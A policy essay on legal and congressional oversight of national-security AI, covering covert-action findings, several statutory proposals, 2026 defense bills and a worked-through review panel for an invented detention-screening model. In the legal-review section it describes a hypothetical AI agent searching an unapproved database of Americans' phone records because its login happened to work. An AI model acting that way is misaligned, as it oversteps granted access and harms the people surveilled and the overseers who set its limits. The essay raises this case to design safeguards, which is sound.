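The statute leaves the earlier steps to the president. Typically, the CIA drafts a proposal and its lawyers review it. The NSC staff then send it to other departments, whose lawyers examine the draft finding together. The deputies and principals debate the policy before the president signs. A president could skip the lawyers' meeting without breaking the statute, but a finding must not authorize a crime, and those lawyers are the people most likely to spot one. The statute does not mention international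 law, so a finding can be valid even if the action violates another country's sovereignty.

The president must report the signed finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", however, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight": the top Republican and Democrat in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. The president may also give no advance notice, but must then explain the delay and inform the full committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase the statute does not define.

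Congress tightened these rules in 2010. If the president tells only the eight congressional leaders, he or she must now give the other members of the intelligence committees a general description of the finding. After 180 days, the president must either give the full committees access or send the eight leaders a new written statement of reasons for withholding it. The president can repeat that statement every 180 days without limit. The same amendments entitle the committees to ask for material on the legal basis of a covert action.

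### What the finding changed, and what Congress still misses

A signed finding makes it very hard for a president to deny having approved a covert action, and it gives investigators a name and a date. The ban on retroactive approval ruled out the method Sporkin had used.

But a finding can be so broad that the president's signature reveals little about what he approved. On September 17, 2001, President Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain terrorism suspects. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2014 that this document did not mention interrogation. The CIA and OLC later worked out the brutal interrogation methods in secret. The CIA told only the Senate committee's chairman and vice chairman about the program. The other members learned of it on September 6, 2006, the day Bush announced it publicly.

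Congress itself created the option of notifying only the Gang of Eight. In 1980 President Carter, fearing a leak, did not tell the intelligence committees in advance about his attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh suggested briefing a smaller group in future, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The sponsors of the resulting law expected presidents to use this option only in rare cases, and expected the eight to decide when to tell their colleagues. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* still listed whether either expectation had been met as an open question.

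Briefed members cannot veto a covert action. Their main power is over money, but the CIA can usually start an operation with money from a reserve fund that Congress has already filled. Members can try to stop Congress from refilling the fund the next year, but a short operation may be over by then. They would also have to explain their reasons to their colleagues first.

Members may also be unable to judge what they hear. Critics of these briefings complain that participants cannot take notes or consult their own lawyers. The White House had briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. In July 2003 he wrote to Vice President Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate the program, let alone endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He kept a copy of the letter as proof of his concerns, and the wiretapping continued.

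Defenders of notifying only eight senior members of Congress argue that a leak could kill people and that these members can object directly to the president. Their objections can deter an administration when the president needs their support, but the deterrent is much weaker when the leaders of the president's own party do not want to object. Rockefeller's case suggests that notifying members without giving them expert help mostly makes them share the blame.

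### Deeks's statute for high-risk AI

Deeks describes her version of this process in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023). Her statute would apply to an AI tool if using it carried a significant risk of killing people, or if a leak about it could foreseeably cause serious harm to the country's diplomatic or military relations. She took this test largely from the covert-action statute, which uses similar wording to define the major new steps that the president must report. The test would cover the lethal, detention and cyber tools that worry her most, along with tools that lead directly to a prosecution.

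No agency could use such a tool until the president had signed an "AI Determination". This document would:

- briefly describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it;
- determine that using it is necessary to promote national security;
- assess that its use would not violate the Constitution or US law;
- conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Deeks said in her interview with Rozenshtein that the president would act on recommendations from the national security agencies and their lawyers. Her draft does not require an interagency legal review, but she expects the executive branch to create one because officials would need someone to check the legal claims before the president signed them. The history of covert action supports this expectation, but also shows that the White House can choose to leave lawyers out.

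The president would have to notify certain committees soon after signing, and then keep them informed of significant failures and changes in how agencies used the tool. This notice requirement is weaker than the covert-action rule because Deeks does not specify that notice must come before the first use. The proposal is stricter about domestic influence. The covert-action statute prohibits operations intended to influence American politics or media, and Deeks suggests also prohibiting uses of AI that are highly likely to do so, whatever their purpose. A deepfake aimed at a foreign audience could break that rule if Americans were likely to see and believe it.

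If Congress thought this too much work for the president, Deeks would let cabinet members sign instead. The Pentagon had hundreds of AI projects by 2026, so some delegation might be unavoidable. But the president's signature made the covert-action statute effective. A defense secretary who signed for a Pentagon tool would be approving a request from the secretary's own department.

Deeks's position on nuclear weapons seems to have become stricter. In 2023 she listed tools that could start a nuclear attack among those that might need a presidential signature. According to Patel, her 2025 book proposes banning AI in nuclear command and control and creating a Joint Committee on AI in Congress. A ban suits this case better than an approval process because a mistake could be irreversible. Congress would have to define the ban's scope carefully, since "command and control" could include software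 that helps analysts detect incoming missiles as well as software that launches nuclear weapons.

The statute would give Congress information and leave it to decide how to respond. Deeks imagines a hearing at which officials admit that a tool found a hidden missile site but also caused the bombing of a village, after which Congress cuts off money for the tool until it becomes more accurate. Defunding a tool is more practical than defunding a covert raid, since agencies need continuing funds to run and update software. But Congress would have to be willing to act, and Rozenshtein doubted that it would be while both parties saw AI as a race with China. Deeks conceded that he might well be right.

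### O'Keefe's proposal: no deployment without a vote

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, would require Congress's consent before the government uses the most dangerous AI systems. O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If a few AI systems come to do most of a department's work, their design will matter at least as much as who runs it.

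O'Keefe worries more that AI could remove a check that depends on ordinary employees. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse illegal orders, and the risk of prosecution or disgrace gives them reason to. That risk would not deter an AI system built to obey. Congress could write rules for these systems in advance, but it cannot foresee every design choice or loophole. O'Keefe thinks it could more easily judge one finished system with its test results.

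Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases" in which agencies could not use AI without its approval. O'Keefe suggests including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the United States. One example he gives is a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and government records to find possible crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. A president could use it against political opponents while ignoring allies, and it might use only information the government had collected lawfully. A government lawyer could approve such a system under an any-lawful-use clause, but O'Keefe's proposal would make it illegal until Congress voted for it.

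To get that vote, the president would submit a detailed plan covering the model, its safeguards and test results, who could use it and for what purposes, and which later changes were allowed. Congress could amend the plan, add an expiry date or require regular reports, and would then pass an ordinary law approving that deployment. Employees who knowingly broke the ban, and companies that knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Agencies could still develop and test prototypes, and Congress would approve low-risk classes, such as narrow AI systems, in advance.

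O'Keefe's suggested list protects people in the United States from their own government, while much of Deeks's list covers strikes, cyber operations and conflicts abroad. An autonomous weapon for use overseas would need the president's signature under her statute but might not need a vote under his.

One objection is that Congress is too divided and too slow to approve complex technology. A deadlocked Congress would block a tool under O'Keefe's statute, though not under Deeks's. Useful systems could go unused while the parties fought over something else. Members also lack the expertise to tell a safe system from an unsafe one, and might simply vote with or against the president.

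O'Keefe calls these concerns reasonable but thinks that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. He points out that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in major defense purchases. To give Congress more expertise, he proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with cleared technical staff and secure computers. The office would include separate staff for each party and some nonpartisan experts, and members of Congress could try out prototypes there.

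This answers the objection about expertise better than the one about gridlock. An office like this would have given Rockefeller someone to ask, but technical advisers can't make a divided Congress vote. O'Keefe doubts that more resources will wake Congress from its "current slumber". His best protection against gridlock is to keep the list of protected uses short. Enforcement is another weakness, because the Justice Department would have to prosecute officials of the administration it serves. The penalties might deter companies more than officials, because company lawyers would have to consider how a later administration might view their clients' conduct.

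### Hathaway's remedies for secret lawyering

Deeks and O'Keefe want Congress to regulate particular tools. Hathaway instead makes four proposals to help outsiders challenge the executive's reading of the law, whatever weapon or program is involved.

One proposal would give Congress its own version of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), led by a general counsel whom the leaders of both houses would appoint for about ten years. The Pentagon has roughly 10,000 lawyers, while each congressional committee on national security has at most a handful with the right clearances. OLC's published opinions on national security all approve what the president wanted to do, and no comparable body responds to them. The new office could publish competing opinions, which would not bind the president but could be cited by a judge or a military lawyer with doubts.

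Hathaway's second proposal suggests that the House or Senate could authorize a committee to sue over military spending that Congress had not permitted. Courts that turned individual members away have been more willing to hear a committee that acts for a whole chamber. In 2020, a federal appeals court ruled that the House Judiciary Committee could sue to enforce a subpoena. Subpoenas are an easier case than wars, though, and a judge who heard a lawsuit over military spending might still defer to the president.

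Committees would also gain the power to put a precise legal question about a known operation to the president, who would have 15 days to answer in writing. The chief lawyers of the agencies involved would sign the answer, which would have to be fit for publication but could have a classified appendix. The intelligence committees can already ask for existing documents on the legal basis of intelligence activities, but the executive can claim that legal advice is privileged. A new explanation written for Congress would avoid much of that problem. Hathaway does not propose forcing the release of the Lawyers Group's own papers, because she expects that the lawyers would then write down even less.

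This is the most useful of the four for the problems in the boat-strike case, where the public still cannot read OLC's opinion. A signed public answer would have let outside specialists start testing within weeks the claim that the country was at war with drug cartels. Lawyers who expected to sign it might also have objected earlier. The power would work less well for covert actions, which the government cannot publicly acknowledge. Hathaway warns that the power might tempt presidents to give more operations to the CIA.

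Her last proposal is an "outcasting council", a group of countries that would coordinate economic sanctions against states that break international law. The United States would have no veto over these sanctions, although it can veto action against itself in the UN Security Council. The council could also publish its reasoning, which would challenge the executive's private interpretation of international law. This proposal is the least likely of the four to restrain Washington, because many of the countries that might join depend on American trade and military protection.

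Hathaway published these four ideas as Joe Biden prepared to take office, hoping that Trump's first term had convinced Democrats to limit the presidency. Biden's term ended without any of them in place.

### The 2026 bills and the new Congress

The most detailed AI rules to advance in 2026 came from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which finished its draft of the annual defense bill on June 10. The draft would put the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons into law, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also specify that human judgment requires operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and requires the system to record the data and logic it used to select targets. A separate repository would collect reports of failures and near misses.

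Those records could help a lawyer or inspector find out why an AI-assisted strike hit the wrong building, which might otherwise be difficult. But the approval itself would stay inside the Pentagon. The draft also relies on the department's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds.

The draft prohibits using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is narrower than the ban in Deeks's book, and it does not cover using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to prohibit in a separate bill. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. The text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, and Republicans accepted it. It also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

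By mid-October the full House had passed its own defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). That month the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in the final version. The December 8 text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) combines the defense bill with the annual intelligence bill. Its AI provisions include a pilot program that would use automated tools to protect the data in AI systems. The Senate committee's rules on human judgment will bind the Pentagon only if the final act contains them and Trump signs it.

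Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), predicts hearings and subpoenas on AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer (2026), argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

That is a serious obstacle for Deeks's and O'Keefe's proposals, since each asks a president to accept new limits on the presidency. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Supporters could attach a modest version to the next defense bill, which Trump would be reluctant to veto over one provision. Some steps don't need the president's signature. From January, a committee chair can ask the administration for a signed legal explanation and subpoena it if the administration refuses, and a simple House majority can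 authorize a lawsuit to enforce the subpoena.

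## A legal review for AI, worked through

Even if Congress passed Deeks's statute, someone in the executive branch would have to examine each AI tool before the president approved it. Without the statute, that examination would be the main legal check. Deeks's Just Security essay names the drone and cyber processes as models but does not set out the steps. Officials built those processes to judge plans for particular operations, and an AI system differs from such a plan in ways that affect almost every step.

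### How a system differs from a single act

Barron's opinion on al-Awlaki concerned one man, and the operation ended when missiles hit his car. Software that sorts thousands of people a day has no such end point. Patel raised this problem about notices to Congress, but it applies equally to legal review. Lawyers cannot approve every output, so they have to approve the use of a particular model for a particular purpose, in a particular place and within set limits. Biden's country plans for drone strikes similarly set standing conditions, but lawyers still reviewed each name under those plans. They could not do that for a system that produces thousands of names.

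A lawyer can ask a human analyst for reasons, but an AI system's reasons are hard to recover, and Deeks understands that making a system easier to explain tends to make it less effective. Reviewers therefore have to rely heavily on how often the system is right across a group of people, though the law often requires a reason for acting against a particular person.

The supplier holds much of the evidence. Patel, drawing on Deeks's book, writes that companies may be careless or untruthful about their training data, overstate how well their systems work, or refuse to share either the data or the algorithm. Officials can also misunderstand tools the government runs itself. In a case that did not involve AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the surveillance court, according to the Miller Center excerpt.

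Software also changes after lawyers have approved it. The Pentagon's guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" sets procedures for AI-assisted development and took effect on September 8 (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If AI helps write more of the code, updates will probably arrive faster than lawyers can review them.

AI agents also complicate legal review because they can take actions that no official chose. Suppose lawyers allow an agent to look up suspects in three databases. The agent finds that its login also works on a fourth, which contains Americans' phone records, and searches that one too because it helps with the task. The lawyers learn of the search afterwards, if at all. They therefore have to examine what an agent can do as well as what it is instructed to do.

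### Why lawyers should come before the code

Deeks described how early legal advice could work for the military in the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022). She calls the process "law-algorithm-law":

1. Lawyers and programmers identify the relevant legal rules and the facts that matter under them. To predict whether someone poses an "imperative threat to security", they might choose past hostile acts, age, earlier detentions, tribal relationships and communications.
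2. Programmers, working with lawyers and military operators, build those facts into the software and train it on past cases. They can set it to show only predictions in which it has high confidence.
3. The software makes a prediction and states its confidence. A military lawyer then decides whether the person meets the legal test and advises the commander.

Choosing the facts is partly a legal decision. If the model learns to treat tribal membership as a sign of danger, a lawyer who joins at the third stage may see only a score. Removing that factor could then mean retraining the model and renegotiating the contract. Deeks adds that early legal work makes it easier for officials outside the Pentagon to take part, and may force the government to agree on which body of law governs an operation.

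The speed-limit experiment shows how many legal questions programmers settle when nobody has settled them beforehand. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, by Lisa Shay and three co-authors (listed in Robohub's *We Robot Conference*, 2013), reports the experiment. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy (Ars Technica, *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*, 2013). They had two weeks to write software that would issue tickets from a Toyota Prius's speed records and a list of speed limits.

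The 52 students worked separately with records from a single commute of about an hour. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A police officer would normally treat a minute of speeding as one offense and ignore a mile or two per hour over the limit, but the computer had a continuous stream of readings. The car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set correctly.

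One group used a specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. The researchers concluded that programmers' assumptions could vary widely unless the authorities took precautions, such as drafting a specification and testing the software rigorously. This supports Deeks, though the students had no legal training and a professional team might have asked more questions. The blogger gauntlet173, in *ICAIL 2021*, describes a later experiment in which three people translated the same legislation into code. Their rules were 16% similar in the first week and 38% similar in the second.

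In a machine learning system, these choices are hidden in the labels on the training data. A programmer may never write a rule defining a member of an armed group, because the model learns from past cases that somebody has labeled. If the people labeled as members include some whom soldiers detained by mistake, the model learns from those mistakes. Lawyers would need to ask how the labels were confirmed, because they could not find this out by reading the code.

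### An invented case

This case and its numbers are invented. American forces are fighting an armed group in a foreign city. The Pentagon wants to buy a model that screens the phone, travel and payment records of 100,000 residents and flags possible members, whom soldiers might then detain. Fifty of the residents are members. The model catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

These rates sound good, but there are so few members that the wrong flags greatly outnumber the right ones. The table gives the average results of one screening, before and after an update that doubles the false-flag rate:

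| | Approved version | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Other people flagged | 999.5 | 1,999 |
| Total flags | 1,047 | About 2,047 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| Time to check them at 20 minutes each | 349 hours | 682 hours |

In the approved version, about 21 of every 22 people flagged do not belong to the group. Checking them all would take nine analysts most of a working week. After the update, the same analysts would have about ten minutes for each person.

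The model is still useful. A resident picked at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a member, while a flagged resident has a 1 in 22 chance. Checking all 100,000 people would take more than 33,000 hours. A lawyer who rejected the model outright would deprive the military of a good way to decide whom to look at. The legal danger is that soldiers will treat a flag as proof of membership.

Human checking reduces that danger less than one might expect. Suppose the analysts wrongly confirm only 5% of the innocent people and confirm 95% of the members. The final list would then contain about 50 innocent people and 45 members, so more than half of the people on it would be innocent. After the update, it would contain about 100 innocent people and 45 members, even if the analysts' error rates stayed the same with half the time for each person.

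### The trigger and the file

A review of this kind could combine parts of the earlier processes. It would begin whenever software could put a named person on a list for killing, detention or surveillance, or could disrupt a foreign network by itself. It would apply even if a human made the final choice. The 2024 framework supports this trigger because it presumed software was high-impact if it labeled people as security threats in ways that could affect their liberty.

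A trigger tied to weapons, like the one in Directive 3000.09, could miss this model because the model doesn't fire anything. A trigger based on possible effects on people also avoids the dispute over definitions that CSIS and Tan discuss.

As under the directive, the agency would have to recognize that its software needs review. It could avoid review by calling the model a research aid, or by running a "pilot" in which soldiers actually detain people. To make this harder, each agency's lawyers could send the NSC legal adviser a short signed note about every borderline tool they had decided not to submit, and any member of the review panel could ask to examine one of those tools. An agency could still avoid review by not sending the note.

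The directive's timing is worth copying. Lawyers would review the plan before the Pentagon chose the data or signed a contract, and the finished model before anyone used it.

The file matters most, because OLC relied on facts from its clients in both the al-Awlaki and boat-strike opinions. For this model, it would contain:

- the purpose, the legal basis, and everything that could happen to a flagged person;
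- the origin of the training data, and how officials confirmed that past "members" were members;
- error rates from testers who work for neither the program nor the supplier, using records from a similar city;
- the expected number of flags, the number of analysts and the minutes available for each flag;
- every database the software can open and every action it can take without asking.

The 2024 framework called for much of this, including how the agency would measure and limit errors. But it did not call for an estimate of what share of the flags would be right in actual use, and a supplier can honestly give a misleading figure for that. Suppose the supplier tests the model on 1,000 known members and 1,000 other people. The model flags 950 members and ten others, so 99% of its flags are right. The update lowers that figure only to 98%. In the city, where members are rare, 4.5% of the model's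 flags are right before the update and 2.3% after it.

The contract is the best place to secure the supplier's evidence. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn the 2026 memorandum's policies into contract requirements. Those requirements could give government testers access to the model and a description of its training data. A supplier with an indispensable product might refuse, and even an honestly prepared file could be wrong if the city differed from the test data. The miss rate would also be hard to measure in the field, because members the model misses do not come to anyone's attention.

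### The panel and its legal standard

The NSC legal adviser would chair the panel. Its other lawyers would come from the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs, State, Justice, the CIA and the intelligence director's office, much as they do in the Lawyers Group. The panel would also need a civil liberties officer and at least one engineer from outside the program. Deeks argues in the Miller Center excerpt that lawyers should demand to work closely with engineers. She also warns of groupthink when only a few officials can judge a tool, so two engineers from different agencies would be better than one.

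One member would be assigned to argue against approval, as Hathaway and Said both recommended. Legal and factual objections overlap, because a lawyer cannot judge whether a detention is lawful without knowing how often the software is wrong.

The boat-strike review, which was unanimous only after the White House had dismissed at least one lawyer who had doubts, shows how this step can fail. A president could shrink this panel the same way. Rules that assign seats to offices would at least make an empty seat visible, but they could not protect the person holding it from dismissal.

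The panel would apply the best-view standard, which could change the result. Its members would first ask whether American forces have authority to detain people in the city, and then whether a flagged person meets the legal test. A lawyer seeking the best reading could hardly accept a flag alone as proof of an imperative threat, since a flagged person is probably not a member. Under the legally available standard, a lawyer could approve on the grounds that no treaty sets a minimum accuracy for software and that a soldier makes the final decision.

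The law sets no percentage at which a flag becomes good enough evidence, so Bauer's doubts about a single "best view" have some force. If the members find the law unsettled, they should say so in their opinion and set out the strongest opposing argument. The more serious danger is that they adopt the standard on paper and abandon it in practice, as OLC may have done with the boat strikes.

If the lawyers disagreed, the question would go to OLC, then the Attorney General and finally the president. The president could still approve the model against the panel's advice.

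### Dissent, conditions and updates

Each member would sign the opinion or write a dissent, and the opinion and any dissents would go to the official who decides whether to use the model. This procedure would follow the "documented dispute resolution process" in the 2022 draft of the cyber rules, rather than the Lawyers Group's non-papers. The public knows of Colonel Meagher's objection to the boat strikes only because journalists reported it. A written dissent would also help an inspector general who later had to investigate a wrongful detention.

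But a lawyer who fears dismissal may decide not to write a dissent. Officials may also put less in writing if they expect outsiders to read it, as Hathaway thinks happened after the Libya and al-Awlaki opinions. Classifying the dissents would reduce that risk but keep them from the public.

Barron's four conditions for killing al-Awlaki are a precedent for approving a use only within limits. The panel could approve the model for deciding whom analysts examine, but forbid soldiers to detain anyone without evidence from another source. Analysts would have at least 20 minutes for each flag, and the software would stop issuing flags once they fell behind. They would see the underlying records but not the model's score, which should make them less likely to defer to it. Unlike Barron's, the approval would expire after six months.

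An agent would also need technical limits. Its login should not work on databases the panel has not approved, because an instruction to stay out may not be enough. If the agent got in anyway, operators would have to stop it and report the breach. The August 2026 cybercrime program has a similar rule for companies that accidentally target an American.

Presidents repeatedly rewrote the policy limits on drone strikes, so the panel should state which of its conditions the law requires. The law probably requires independent evidence, while the 20-minute minimum is policy that a later official could cut.

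Updates need a more exact rule than the "substantially differ" test in Directive 3000.09, because developers might sincerely think a harmful update is an improvement. For example, an update could raise the catch rate from 95% to 98%, finding one or two more members, but add a thousand false flags that a developer might overlook.

A numerical test would help. Independent testers could hold the records of 10,000 people known not to belong to the group and run every update on those records. The approved version would flag about 100 of these people. If an update flagged more than 120, the military would keep using the old version until the panel had met. The testers would have to withhold the records from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the model to pass.

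They should also compare every update with the version the lawyers approved, not with the previous update. Ten updates that each raised the false-flag rate by a tenth would raise it from 1% to about 2.6%, although each change looked small. The testers could measure this drift, whereas nobody could measure drift in the Lawyers Group's secret precedents.

Extending the system to a new city, giving it a new source of data or a new power to act, or adding a consequence for flagged people would also require a fresh review. So would its use by another agency, because an approval covers a use and not the model itself.

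### Who learns of the decision

The congressional committees that oversee the agency would receive notice when the panel approved the model, when it reviewed an update, and when the software exceeded its limits. They would also receive quarterly totals of flags, checks, detentions and confirmed mistakes. Together, the notices and totals partly answer Patel's objection to notices about software that runs continuously. The cyber statutes set a precedent by pairing notices within 48 hours with quarterly briefings.

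Patel also asks whether members of Congress would need case studies or simulations, and whether members and their staff could evaluate that evidence. A table of right and wrong flags would be easier to follow than an account of how the model works. Senator Rockefeller's experience with the NSA's wiretapping suggests that members would also need technical staff who could read the file. Even with that staff, members might choose not to act. Without a new law, the executive could also stop sending the notices.

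The detainee has the strongest reason to find a mistake. Whoever reviews the detention should know that software first suggested the name, how often its flags are right, and what other evidence there is. The detainee should learn as much of this as security allows. The military might object that disclosure would teach the group how to avoid the software. That is a good reason to withhold the software's method, but not its error rate.

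### Where the review fits in the two memorandums

The rescinded 2024 framework had a natural place for most of these steps, and the 2026 memorandum has fewer:

| Step | 2024 framework (rescinded) | 2026 memorandum (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-impact determination for every existing or planned use | Governance policy under section 3(c), if it includes a high-impact category |
| File | Risk and impact assessment | Standard test methods under section 5(f) |
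| Panel | Legal seat on the agency's own governance board | No provision, but agency heads must review their rules every year and could add one |
| Updates | Periodic reviews, and reassessment of waivers after significant changes | Government approval before a supplier materially changes a system |
| Notice | Inventory and waivers sent to the National Security Advisor | Reporting requirements under section 3(c) |

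One more sentence in the framework could have required every high-impact determination to go to the outside panel with the risk assessment. If a commander had wanted the model immediately, the chief AI officer could have waived the independent evaluation. That waiver should have required the panel's agreement, and no one should have been able to waive the legal review. The NSC legal adviser could also have checked the annual inventory against the panel's files and asked about any system that was missing.

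The 2026 memorandum does not prohibit such a review. Opponents would cite its instructions to remove "unnecessary barriers" and supply advanced models "without delay". Supporters could reply that it also requires AI to comply with applicable laws, and that someone has to check whether it does.

Section 3(c) is the best opening for a legal review, but a cybersecurity committee will help write the policy, and President Trump has designated the NSA director as national manager for the systems it covers (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). The White House would probably have to deliberately bring in the Justice and State Departments.

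The rule on suppliers' changes offers a less obvious way to get updates reviewed, because an official will already have to consider each major one. That official could send the panel any update that failed the numerical test. But the White House wrote the rule to stop companies from interfering with military systems, and it may not cover changes by the government's own engineers.

The memorandum also contains a useful precedent for personal responsibility. An agency head who makes an exception for a supplier that has repeatedly broken the policies must report the exception in writing to two senior White House officials within 30 days, and may not delegate the task. The same duty could apply to an agency head who used AI against the panel's advice.

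### Speed, expertise and staff

The military would object that lawyers will delay tools that troops need. Bolton's description of the old cyber process as "frozen solid" makes this a serious concern. But the panel would review the model during the Pentagon's contract negotiations and tests, which take time anyway, and would not see the 1,047 flags. It could have 30 days to decide, after which the dispute would go to more senior officials with the dissents attached.

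An emergency rule could let an agency head use an unreviewed model for two weeks. The Kabul strike shows the risk of such exceptions, because the decisions that get the least checking are often made under heavy pressure. The ban on detaining people without independent evidence should therefore apply in emergencies too.

Delay can also lead to deaths if the new tool is better than the old method. Rozenshtein made this argument to Deeks, comparing military AI with self-driving cars, and said a lawyer might prefer a system that engineers can train over a human whose thinking nobody can see. Deeks accepted that it was reasonable for the US government to think AI might one day follow the law of war better than people do. The panel should therefore compare the model with what soldiers would otherwise rely on. If they were detaining people on tips that were right 2% of the time, a model that was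 right 4.5% of the time would be an improvement, but still not accurate enough to justify a detention.

Deeks expects "steep learning curves" for lawyers and everyone else involved, including programmers, who would have to learn the basics of the law of war. But a lawyer with a calculator can work out the most important fact about the invented model, which is that most of its flags are wrong. Harder questions, such as whether the test data resembles the city, need an engineer. The 2026 memorandum orders the creation of an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government, who could help if they had no ties to the supplier.

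Staffing is the hardest objection to answer. If a tenth of the Pentagon's 378 reported AI uses needed review, lawyers would have about 38 files, or fewer than one a week over a year, not counting updates and other agencies. The Pentagon has plenty of lawyers, but few are likely to have both the clearances and the technical training. The NSC's full-time legal staff is gone, and the Pentagon's responsible AI office was mostly empty in February.

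Patel suggests that Congress require minimum staffing for oversight offices and perhaps tie their funding to an agency's spending on AI. She also considers separating the chief AI officer's two jobs, promoting AI and checking it, though she warns that this could sideline the people who do the checking. The funding link would suit the invented case, because an agency that bought more screening software would also have to pay for more people to review it. The analysts need the same protection as the lawyers, because if the update doubles the flags and the Pentagon hires nobody, they will have ten minutes for each check instead of 20.
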